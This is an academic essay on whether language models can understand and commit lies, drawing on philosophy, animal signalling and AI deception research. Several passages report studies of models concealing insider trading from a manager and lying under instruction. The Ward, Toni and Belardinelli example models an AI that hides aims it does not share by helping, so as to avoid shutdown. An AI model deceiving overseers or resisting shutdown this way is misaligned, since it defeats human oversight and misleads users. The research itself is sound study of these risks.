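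Small changes to a familiar task can reveal whether a model has learned more than the task's usual wording. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe such a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that this changed what the person would believe. Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared if the story stated that people can see what is in a transparent bag. This suggests that the models had missed a fact about bags rather than about beliefs, one that anyone who has handled a bag knows but few people write down.

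Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the prompts in Hagendorff's tasks supply both the goal and everything the burglar knows. A model that picks the wrong room has used this information to work out a deception, but that doesn't show that it has any deceptive aim of its own. Shkolnikov's own experiment resembles the test for the child with the sweet, in which the experimenter changes what the seeker has seen. A model plays an automated trader that has traded on a confidential tip and must tell its manager, Amy, whether it had inside information. In one version, Amy doesn't know about the tip. In the other, she has read the message containing it, so a denial can't mislead her.

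Shkolnikov measured how strongly two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, leaned towards concealment before they produced an answer. The lean was 33 percentage points stronger for Gemma and 13 for Qwen when Amy didn't know. A fixed habit of denying wrongdoing would not produce this difference. But the difference depended heavily on how the question was phrased, at 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions and only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. Somebody trying to mislead Amy would do so however she phrased the question. Both models also concealed more, by about 48 and 24 points, when the prompt described the tactic than when it supplied only a goal and a reason to conceal.

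*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examines the reasons that a model from the French company Mistral gave when judging whether texts were deceptive. Those reasons rarely concerned what the writer intended and mostly concerned whether the claims seemed accurate. The five- and six-year-olds in the comic-strip study also tended to judge by accuracy. A newer model might do better, but the Mistral model's training text presumably included a great many discussions of honest mistakes, so learning from such text doesn't guarantee that a learner will use the distinction between mistakes and lies.

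### One belief behind sixteen answers

To lie, a speaker must say something that contradicts what he believes. If a model's answers on some subject varied freely with the wording of the question, it would have no belief to misreport. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models are more consistent than that, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player had that role. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

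For each case, they gave the model sixteen prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, *z*, could account for all sixteen responses. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how strongly the model believes, for instance, that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

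logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). If β is positive, a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. Each kind of decision has its own α and β. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −α/β, and a larger β makes the switch between them sharper. The formula is deliberately rigid. With enough flexibility, one number could reproduce any behaviour at all, and a good fit would mean nothing.

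Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the most capable models, the predictions were also accurate in a domain not used to fit the formula.

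This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a belief, at least about yes-or-no questions under uncertainty. The belief may be wrong, since a model could consistently suspect an innocent player in Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs change as a model reasons about a case, so some may belong to a single run rather than to the model in general. Because the prompts gave the models no reason to misreport anything, the study doesn't show whether a model could recognise a lie of its own.

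Shkolnikov found a case in which models reported a choice they had never made. He told them to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so any choice would have been the same in every run. When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

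If no choice was stated, the later report is false, but it doesn't hide an earlier decision. To distinguish its own lies from its own errors, a model needs some access to what it believed when it answered. Reading about how people remember their secrets isn't enough to give it that access.

### Deception without human beliefs

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress, Thormann tries to avoid the dispute over whether models really have beliefs and intentions by defining weaker, generalized states called g-beliefs and g-desires. Their function is to guide behaviour together, so that if the g-belief is accurate, the behaviour tends to bring about what the system g-desires. The two must also be able to vary independently. A table has neither state because it cannot behave differently, but a thermostat qualifies because it registers one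 temperature, has another as its target, and responds differently if either changes.

On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives somebody if three conditions hold:

- Its behaviour causes the other to g-believe something false, or prevents them from g-believing the truth.
- The system itself g-believes the truth.
- It behaves this way because it g-desires that effect on the other's beliefs and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it.

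This keeps the structure of the traditional definition but requires less than human belief and intention. It still requires more than purely functional definitions do. A thermostat cannot deceive anyone, because it has no g-beliefs about what others believe.

The definition also separates deception from error. Thormann imagines a model that has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, though it doesn't. When a user asks about the emoji, the model says it exists and convinces her by linking to one of the posts. If the model aims to satisfy users, her false belief may serve that goal, so some purely behavioural definitions would count this as deception. Thormann's does not, because the model g-believes what it tells her.

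Whether any current model meets the definition depends on what happens inside it. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that differ between true and false statements, and others that track what a character in a story believes. In an experiment that Thormann discusses, researchers prompted models to lie, then replaced some of the models' internal activity with activity from an honest prompt. The models then answered honestly. Evidence is still missing on whether a model represents how its own answer affects the listener's beliefs. Thormann proposes checking for such a representation and then disrupting it. If the model deceives because of it, the disruption should make the model worse at deceiving.

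Learning from text could plausibly produce states of this kind, since tracking what people believe helps a system predict what they say. A system with these states could deceive in Thormann's sense, but it might still be unable to tell whether someone else had lied or made a mistake.

### Lies and performances

A model that has learned from stories about liars can also write such stories. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this makes it hard to find a clear example of a model that is lying. One of their cases comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates dishonesty from inaccuracy by comparing a model's statements with the beliefs it expresses consistently. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything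 is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked who was likely to have written prompts of this kind, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been performing, like an actor who deceives the king on stage but is not lying to the audience.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen was easier to override. With the prompts from MASK, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it identify itself correctly. Smith and colleagues suggest that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about what it was, which would make its claim to be Qwen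 an honest mistake.

This complicates any test that establishes a model's belief in one context and assumes the model still holds it in another. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), for example, counts a false answer as a lie if the model knows the true one and the prompt either instructs it to mislead or gives it a reason to, as when it plays a salesperson who must sell by any means. This method distinguishes lying from ignorance, but it less easily distinguishes lying from playing a part or from a change of belief.

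Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, explain that role-played deception is hard to tell apart from a model's own because the better a model plays a liar, the more it behaves like one. They propose varying the incentives and the cues about character separately. Deception that comes from a model's own desires should respond more to the incentives, while role-play should respond more to the cues. They also suggest checking whether the model's internal states that resemble beliefs change whenever it changes character, which would support the view that only the characters have beliefs. But if a model never drops a character, it becomes unclear what distinguishes playing that character from having its beliefs.

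Role-play is a bigger problem for catching a model in a lie than for judging whether it understands lying. An actor improvising a convincing swindler must know what the victim believes and which statements would mislead him. A model that did this well in unfamiliar situations would have much of the same knowledge, even if it never lied to anyone. But to understand lying, it would also have to apply the concept outside the story, for instance by recognising that one of its own false reports was an error and not a lie.

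### Telling a false record from a true one

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, takes a middle position on what text can provide. The paper starts from a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and eventually impersonates one of the people. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus's messages would have no connection with the things the two people discuss. Philosophers have replied that words can refer to things through the history of their use, even when a machine produces them. Reynolds doesn't dispute this reply but argues that a system's words may refer to the world even if the system has no way of finding and repairing a new mistake.

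The people who wrote the training text often took measurements, corrected one another and withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. If the effects of this checking survive in what a model learns, the model's statements have what Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires that a new discrepancy between statement and fact can still affect what the system produces. Corrective control also requires the system to be able to detect and repair the discrepancy.

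Reynolds illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it using a calibrated instrument, and can detect a wrong reading by checking the instrument's logs and standards. A model working from text alone may produce it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the laboratory can discover whether this figure is wrong.

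The model, tools, records and reviewers exercise control together, and that control varies with the task. A coding agent may be able to correct its program but have no way to correct a claim about lead. Shanahan's condition that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence therefore has to be checked for each task. Reynolds also makes predictions that experiments could refute. Access to records should help mainly where missing records are the problem, and training on human preferences should make answers suit a conversation better before it makes them more answerable to the facts.

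Applied to lying, this position suggests that a learner could get much of the concept from text and still be bad at recognising particular lies. Text can help with recognising them, though. The Donation of Constantine is a document in which the emperor supposedly gave the pope power over the western empire. In 1440, the scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed it as a forgery, largely by showing that its Latin did not belong to Constantine's time. A model could in principle detect a forgery in the same way. It could also learn from corrections and retractions which kinds of statement often turn out to be false.

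But Valla could do this only because the forgery disagreed with other texts that he had reason to trust. Suppose a town clerk records that the well was clean. In one version of the story, he is telling the truth. In the other, he writes the same words to hide an outbreak of disease and destroys every document that might contradict him. A model trained on the surviving text would be the same in both versions, so it could not have learned in the second that the clerk had lied. Even where other documents survive, counting how many agree may not help, because the clerk's claim would look well supported if enough people had copied it in good faith.

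A historian with only those documents would do no better, so the example doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of a lie. But she could look for evidence that the clerk never controlled, such as graves from the year of the outbreak. Defenders of the text view still have to explain how a learner with no such evidence could tell the two records apart or, if it couldn't, why its ability to use the words "true" and "false" amounts to understanding the difference.

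## The view that deception needs only signals and conflicting interests

The first two views try to explain how a learner gets the ideas of belief and falsehood. A third view holds that deception doesn't depend on anyone having these ideas. Some harmless snakes, for example, have coloured rings like those of the venomous coral snake. The rings deter predators even if no snake knows what a predator believes. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the traditional definition excludes much of the deception found among animals, because it requires an intention to cause a false belief. Many researchers therefore define a deceptive signal as one that misleads the receiver and benefits the sender.

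There is a good case for this view. A bird that loses its food to a false alarm loses the same amount whether the caller planned the trick or acted from habit. The functional definition also comes with an explanation of deception that the traditional one lacks. If receivers benefit from relying on a signal and a sender can gain by misusing it, selection or learning will tend to produce misuse. On this view, only some deceivers understand what they are doing, and that understanding isn't needed to explain why deception occurs.

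### How a signal gets a meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic model, the signalling game, in 1969. Chance picks one of several states of the world. A sender sees the state and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get a reward if the receiver chooses it. Suppose food is in either the left or the right box, and the sender can flash a red or a green light. Red can stand for left and green for right, or the other way round. Both codes work perfectly, and at the start nothing favours either.

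Lewis assumed rational players who understood the game, but Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes learners who understand nothing about it. The sender has an urn of red and green balls for each state. When the food is on the left, the sender draws a ball from the "left" urn and flashes its colour. The receiver has an urn for each colour, with balls that determine which box it opens. If the receiver finds the food, both players put their ball back and add another of the same kind. The first successes are luck, but each makes the same combination more likely next time. Skyrms cites a proof that with two equally likely states, this process leads to one of the two perfect codes with probability one.

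Natural selection can do the same work. In the model that Skyrms uses, the share *p*(A) of a population that follows strategy A changes at the rate

d*p*(A)/d*t* = *p*(A) · [*U*(A) − *U*]

where *U*(A) is the average payoff of that strategy and *U* the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy spreads if it does better than average. From almost any starting mixture, the population ends up with one code or the other.

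The Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels built an artificial counterpart in which agents also had to perceive the things they named. In his Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999, software agents took turns controlling cameras pointed at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One agent chose a shape and produced a word for it, inventing one if necessary, and another guessed which shape the word referred to. After a wrong guess, the first agent indicated the right shape, and both adjusted their links between words and features such as colour or position. Over many of these language games, the agents developed a largely shared vocabulary that nobody had programmed.

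Steels's agents had a shared world in the full sense, since they perceived the same shapes and came to sort them in similar ways. But speaker and hearer both did better when the hearer guessed correctly, so the speaker had nothing to gain from using a misleading word.

### Adding a conflict of interest

Now suppose that in one round out of five, the sender in the box game does better if the receiver opens the wrong box, because the sender can then eat the food alone. The receiver cannot tell these rounds from the others. The players already have a code, so the signals can be called "left" and "right". The sender gives the wrong signal in the rounds where it gains from doing so and the correct signal in the other four fifths.

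Before any signal, the probability that the food is on the left is 0.5. After the signal "left", it is

P(left | "left") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

One way to measure this change is the logarithm log₂(0.8 / 0.5), which is about 0.68 bits. A full bit would mean that the probability had doubled. The change is the same when the food is on the right, because the receiver sees the same signal, but the probability of the true state has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaged over honest and misleading rounds, a signal provides about 0.28 bits about where the food is, compared with one bit if the sender never misled.

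Even a receiver that knew all this should keep trusting the signal. It finds the food in 80 per cent of rounds if it opens the box the signal names, and in only 50 per cent if it guesses. More generally, if a share *q* of the signals is misleading, trusting them succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, which is better than guessing as long as *q* is below one half. At one half, the signal carries no information. Above one half, the receiver would do better to open the other box.

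The limit is one half only because both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose that a bird loses one unit of food by fleeing, and the equivalent of a hundred units by ignoring a real hawk. The bird should then flee whenever the chance of a hawk is above one in a hundred, even if most alarms are false. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) reports that most alarm calls are false in some species, and describes capuchin monkeys that give false predator calls and take the food that others abandon.

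The urns can also produce a misleading sender. This happens if the sender has separate urns for the rounds in which interests conflict, and a ball is added whenever the receiver opens the wrong box. The receiver usually opens the box the signal indicates, so the wrong signal usually adds a ball, and the sender comes to send it more often. The sender never needs information about what the receiver believes.

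### Robots that learned to mislead and to hide

In 2007, Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues published an experiment in which robots evolved misleading signals that nobody had designed. Groups of small wheeled robots moved around an arena containing a food source and a poison source that looked alike from a distance. Each robot could emit blue light and see the light of others. A simple neural network linked its sensors to its wheels and light, and an artificial genome set the strength of the connections. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time spent at the poison. The researchers bred each new generation from the genomes of successful robots, with random changes.

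The experiments varied whether the robots in a group were genetically similar and whether selection favoured successful groups or successful individuals. Useful signals readily evolved when group members were similar or when whole groups were selected together. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to light up away from the food. Other robots still tended to drive towards the light, and the groups performed worse than comparable groups that couldn't signal.

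This fits the model well, including the receivers' continued trust. Early in evolution, robots gathered at the food while still emitting light more or less at random, so most of the light came from there and following it helped robots find food. Senders could exploit that response later.

Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller studied the signals near food more closely in 2009. The robots again began by emitting light at random, and because they gathered at the food, their light revealed its position. Since they competed for space there, selection soon favoured robots that emitted less light near the food. They never stopped completely, because selection for hiding the light weakened as the light became less informative. These robots mostly withheld information, whereas those of 2007 sent signals that drew others to the wrong place. Both behaviours evolved because they benefited the robots that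 showed them, although the robots were too simple to represent what another robot believed.

### Skyrms's definition and its critics

Skyrms turned the pattern in these games into a definition, which Fallis and Lewis quote. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another one. Sending it is deception if the sender does so systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. In the box game, each wrong signal lowers the probability of the food's true location from 0.5 to 0.2, the sender eats, and the receiver goes hungry, so the sender deceives. These probabilities depend only on how often each signal occurs in each state and need not be anyone's beliefs, so the definition applies even to bacteria.

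Fallis and Lewis agree that a deceptive signal is one that misleads and benefits its sender, but they think Skyrms defined both parts wrongly. They object first that his definition of misleading fails when there are more than two possible states. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a player lifts the third cup and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from one third to one half. Since one of those cups is also empty, the probability of a false state has risen, and Skyrms's definition counts the player as misinformed even though she has only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate.

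Skyrms also measures the sender's benefit by comparing its payoff with what it would have received if the receiver had known the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would have got 0 from a fully informed receiver, so it benefits by Skyrms's measure. But it could have got 12 by sending an uninformative signal. Selection would therefore not keep the misleading signal in use, and the sender may just be making a mistake. In another game, the sender has too few signals to tell the whole truth. Selection favours a false signal, which brings the sender 5, over its only alternative, which brings 2. Yet by Skyrms's measure the sender doesn't benefit, because it would have got 10 from a fully informed receiver. For Fallis and Lewis, the benefit must explain why the sender keeps misleading. They don't require that the receiver loses, because people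 also deceive others to help them.

The box game is still a clear case of deception under their corrections, but the corrections undermine Skyrms's counterexample to Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible. The counterexample is a game in which, according to Skyrms, every signal deceives. Each signal in that game works by ruling out a state, as the lifted cup does, so Fallis and Lewis deny that any of them misleads. The box game gives Kant some support, because the receiver would stop trusting a signal that misled in most rounds.

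Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, made this dependence part of the definition of deception. He calls uses of a signal deceptive if they would undermine it by becoming more common. This works for the box game, but Fallis and Lewis describe another game in which the receiver has a compromise option that is fairly good in two different states. False signals in that game can become more common without changing what the receiver does.

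Gregory McWhirter suggested that a deceiver departs from the way other senders use a signal. That describes a single cheat among honest senders, but in the box game all senders may mislead in the same fifth of cases, and then none departs from normal use. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that functional definitions, Skyrms's in particular, also count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. These disputes arise because, without mentioning what anyone means, it is hard to distinguish being misled from being told too little. None of them concerns whether the sender has a mind.

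### The predator that copies a mating signal

In North America, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. James Lloyd investigated this behavior, and *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) uses it to study deception among animals. Skyrms thought it obvious that the predator deceives the male.

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a numerical version in which a male approaches a patch of forest that may contain a mate, a predator or neither.

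| | Mate | Predator | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, if only mates flash | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, if mates and predators both flash | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first predators to copy the signal meet males that are adapted to the middle row. For these males, a flash lowers the probability of a predator to zero just when one is present, so they are misled. But if the males adapt to the copying, a flash doubles the probability of a predator, from one sixth to one third, which shifts the probabilities towards the truth when a predator is present. A male may still do best to approach, because a mate is twice as likely as a predator, and so the predator keeps eating males.

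Fallis and Lewis accepted the consequence in their first paper. They argued that, like the lifted cup, the flash only rules out the possibility that nobody is there, so the predator is sneaky but doesn't deceive. They later changed their minds. *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, on which the mimic does mislead and deceive the male.

Someone might suspect the problem lies in how accuracy is measured. A reader of the essay describes a person looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and one third point in the opposite direction. The object is north, but a hostile witness says "south". This raises the probability of north from 1/4 to 1/3, but it raises the probability of south to 2/3, so the person walks the wrong way.

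If only the probability of the truth counts, the witness has improved the seeker's information. But the seeker's error rises from 0.75 to about 0.89 on the Brier score, a standard measure of error that also counts confidence in particular wrong answers. The Brier score therefore helps with the hostile witness but not with the firefly, because the error falls from about 1.06 to 0.89 when a predator flashes at an adapted male.

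Skyrms and Barrett reject the idea that the flash has two meanings, "mate" and "predator", or the single meaning "mate or predator". The same treatment would make the signal "left" in the box game mean "left, with probability 0.8", and neither signal could then ever be false. They object that it would also make a market trader's "This is a genuine Rolex" true, if it meant only that he is the sort of person who says so.

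They propose to read a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Females and males both gain when a male finds a mate, so the flash means "I am a receptive female of your species". The flash is false when a predator produces it, no matter how often predators do so. In the box game, "left" means left because the players use it that way in the rounds where both want the receiver to find the food. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Jonathan Birch takes the meaning from the nearest stable arrangement in which different states have different signals. The two proposals often agree, but Birch's can assign a meaning even when the nearest such arrangement is far from how the animals behave.

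The common-interest rule seems right about the firefly. If the predators disappeared, males would still do well to approach flashes. If the mates stopped flashing, males that approached would only get eaten, and the response would die out. The predator's use of the flash therefore depends on the mate's, but not the reverse. The predator's flash is a false signal, and one can reasonably call it deceptive. Calling it a lie would go further, because a liar must believe the statement is false. A biologist who knows the payoffs can use the rule to identify what the flash means, but neither the predator nor the male needs to know its meaning.

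In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) question whether deception needs signals, since a stick insect that looks like a twig deceives without sending a message. They define deception as imitation whose function is to cause a false representation in the receiver, the same one the imitated thing would have caused. This definition covers the firefly and the stick insect without requiring the deceiver to have intentions. But it requires a receiver that can represent something falsely, a requirement Skyrms used probabilities to avoid.

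### Definitions for artificial agents

Functional definitions appeal to AI researchers because researchers disagree about whether artificial agents have beliefs. Kenton and colleagues adapted one from biology for language models. In outline, an agent deceives a person if she responds to its output in a way that would be appropriate if some false claim were true, and her response benefits the agent. Benefit can mean a higher reward in training, which researchers can measure. Under this definition, an untrue output that doesn't benefit the agent is an error rather than deception.

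This definition makes deception easy to test for, but it can misclassify mistakes. If the model is rewarded when the user is satisfied, its answer about the seahorse emoji in Thormann's example counts as deception, although the model was simply wrong.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) draws on that definition to describe when an agent has an incentive to deceive. In its main example, an AI system is equally likely to share a person's aims or not, and only the system can observe which. The system can help people or refuse, and the person then decides whether to shut it down. It gains 1 for helping if it shares her aims or refusing if it doesn't, and loses 1 otherwise, but it gains 10 for staying on and loses 10 for being shut down. A system that doesn't share her aims therefore does best by helping, as a system that shares them would. The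 paper identifies the incentive to deceive by comparing this game with one in which the person can see whether the system shares her aims. She would act differently in that game, so the system benefits from her not knowing. Agents trained on games with hidden roles face similar payoffs.

A year later, in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli put belief and intention back into their definition of deception, but defined both by behaviour. In their account, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if that effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been secured. A sender deceives a target if it intends to bring about the target's decision and the target believes a false claim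 that the sender does not believe.

These conditions handle errors better. A tennis umpire who misjudges a ball and calls it in gives the player a false belief but doesn't deceive him, because the umpire also believes the ball was in. A submarine crew that correctly reports a minefield over a noisy line doesn't deceive the crew that mishears the report. The definition also doesn't count the model in the emoji example as deceptive, if the model acts on the same falsehood elsewhere.

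This definition of belief has odd results, however. In another example, an army knows whether it is strong or weak, and defends its position either way so that the enemy won't attack. Because the army behaves the same way in both cases, the definition implies that a strong army doesn't believe it is strong, even though it can see that it is. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs and intentions. Researchers could reduce the problem by observing the army in other situations, such as when it decides whether to ask for reinforcements.

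The firefly probably doesn't meet the condition on intention. An individual predatory female with a fixed habit of flashing would presumably keep doing it even if males came to her without it. Selection might remove a flash that no longer brought food over many generations, but the species' history would explain that change, not her reasons.

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) treats deception as a matter of degree rather than forcing every case into "deceptive" or "not deceptive". An agent can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Agents that meet this minimum can differ in skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. The account can therefore describe an agent that is skilled at deception but rarely inclined to it. Dung designed it for language models but hopes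 to extend it to animals. However, the minimum refers to beliefs and goals, so applying it to a robot or a firefly still requires deciding in what sense it has them.

### What the sender and receiver have learned

The signalling model explains why misleading signals appear, why receivers keep trusting them, and when trusting them stops benefiting receivers. It applies equally to a firefly and a swindler because it leaves out most of the differences between them. Skyrms doesn't deny these differences. A sender in his framework may have intentions, and may even want to communicate the state it observes, but the model doesn't depend on this.

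The test for the child with the sweet, in which the experimenter changes what the seeker has seen, shows how little the urn learner understands. Suppose the experimenter replaces the boxes with glass ones, so the receiver can see the food. The urn learner draws from the same urns and sends the same misleading signal. The signal no longer works, but failure removes no balls from the urns, so the learner keeps its habit. A more sophisticated learner would stop sending the signal after enough failures, but it would have to learn by trial and error what someone who understood the trick could see at once.

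The receiver has not learned what a lie is either. Two senders might each give a wrong signal in a fifth of rounds, one because it wants the food for itself, and the other because it has a faulty sensor, although it always wants the receiver to find the food. After "left", the probability that the food is on the left is 0.8 with either sender, so the receiver should open the left box. If it learns only from whether it finds food, its urns will develop in the same way with both. A receiver that can only open boxes does not need to distinguish a liar from a sender that makes mistakes. It would need to if it could also repair the faulty sensor or punish the liar.

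## The view that a liar must have something at stake and answer to others

People, unlike the receiver in the box game, have reasons to care whether a wrong signal came from a liar or a faulty sensor. Suppose Ben finds the left box empty. If he learns that Anna mixed up left and right, he will probably ask her to be more careful. If he learns that she knew where the key was, he has a complaint against her, even if a stranger hands him the key a minute later. The box is empty in both cases, so according to the fourth view, somebody who only compares statements with the world misses what a lie is. On this view, a lie is a breach of something between people, and to understand it a creature must have something to lose and must answer to others for what it says.

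### Inviting trust

Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, holds that a liar breaches trust. He defines lying as being intentionally untruthful while insincerely invoking the listener's trust. A speaker invokes that trust when she presents something as her belief and lets the listener see that she wants him to take it as sincere.

Suppose Alice and Bruce know that there are police on the road and that Clive is eavesdropping. Alice tells Bruce that there are no police, hoping Clive will think she believes it and so believe it himself. Simpson holds that she has tried to deceive Clive but has not lied to him, because she never offered him her word. If he complained, she could answer that she wasn't talking to him. She hasn't lied to Bruce either, because he knows the plan.

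Simpson also discusses two cases from Augustine. In the first, a man knows there are bandits on a road and that his friend distrusts him. To keep the friend safe, he says there are none, expecting the friend to believe the opposite. In the second, the man wants his friend robbed, so he truthfully says there are bandits. Simpson counts neither statement as a lie, because the speaker knows there is no trust to invoke. The traditional definition agrees about both cases, but Simpson's account also explains why a lie seems worse than other tricks. The liar appeals to her listener as a person who can trust her, and then uses that against him.

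On this account, lying takes more sophistication than telling the truth. A liar has to hide one belief and display another, and to understand that words can represent things falsely. She also assumes that her listener cannot see into her mind. Simpson doubts that children start with this assumption and suggests that it develops gradually as they deal with others, perhaps partly from misleading people by accident. Finally, the liar must see her listener as someone who can form beliefs about her beliefs and decide whether to trust her.

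Trust of this kind depends on a shared expectation that people who openly present a belief are sincere. Simpson imagines somebody who sees telling the truth only as a regularity, something people simply do. Others could lie to him, and their lies would puzzle and distress him. But he almost certainly couldn't lie himself, because it wouldn't occur to him that anyone could invoke trust insincerely. A liar, even one who thinks lying is good, knows that speakers choose whether to be sincere and that others expect them to choose sincerity.

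Simpson's account has difficulty with lies to enemies. He says that in war there is no trust to betray, so a "lie" to an enemy is only a deliberate untruth, and a speaker cannot hope to deceive the enemy about her sincerity. But the officers in Sartre's story had good reason to suspect Pablo, and they still went to search the cemetery. If going to look counts as trust, enemies can trust each other a little, and Pablo lied in Simpson's full sense. Trust would then mean little more than willingness to act on someone's word. The account would cover more lies, but it would require less of a relationship than the word "betrayal" suggests.

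### Who can be held to a statement

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give two requirements for a speaker to assert anything. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A fuel gauge illustrates why they require both. Its function is to describe how much fuel is in the tank, but if it reads "full" when the tank is empty, the driver repairs it and cannot sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn derive the second requirement from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

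None of the language models they discuss meets both requirements. A model trained only to predict text produces outputs that do not have the function of describing anything. Further training for correctness, or for staying close to reliable sources, may give its outputs that function, but the people it talks to still cannot sanction it. If lying requires asserting, these models cannot lie.

People can, however, use a model to make assertions on their behalf. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a coat, we can treat the shop as having told her. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy does not solve the problem, because a statement creates commitments between a particular speaker and a particular listener. If the customer asks why she was told this, perhaps nobody at the shop can answer, since nobody there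 knew about the conversation. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position and classes chatbots as proto-assertors, whose speech has some but not all features of assertion.

An absolute ruler whom nobody dares to criticise can certainly lie. The requirement that others be "able to sanction" a liar allows this if it means only that somebody could sanction him, not that anyone does. But anyone who reads it this way must explain why a sanction is possible for the ruler and impossible for a chatbot. Users can rate an answer badly, and developers may use the ratings to train the next model. This resembles complaining to an employer, who then hires somebody else. An agent that traded for years under one name, and lost customers when its claims proved false, would come closer to bearing the consequences itself. In some games, language models already keep a record of how reliable another player has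 been. However, a bad reputation would do the agent little harm if its owner could easily start again under a new name.

The argument also assumes that assertion is a distinct kind of act with its own norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen denies this because what people expect of speakers varies so much with context. If he is right, showing that machines fail the conditions for assertion would not show that they don't lie. Simpson's account is less vulnerable to this objection because he thinks people can sometimes lie with a nod or an ironic remark, as long as they openly present a belief and invite trust in it.

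### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models by considering what speakers owe each other. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Almotahari imagines a woman who asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help. When he says yes and starts to explain where he wants to go, she replies that she was only curious and wishes him luck. Her reply is disrespectful because her question began an exchange that she then owed it to him to continue.

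In a joint activity, respect of this kind must be mutual, since otherwise one person benefits from the other's effort without doing her share. Almotahari uses this requirement to test whether a chatbot has discursive respect for its user. If it did, she would owe it respect in return. But while a person who walks off when a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an apology, a user who closes a chatbot's window in mid-answer owes the chatbot nothing, so it has no such respect for her. Almotahari suggests that the chatbot lacks a kind of vulnerability. Disrespect can make a person feel small or shake her idea of herself, and nothing comparable can happen to present models. Without discursive respect, they cannot be cooperative speakers, so they cannot pass on knowledge by giving their word, which is what Almotahari means by assertion.

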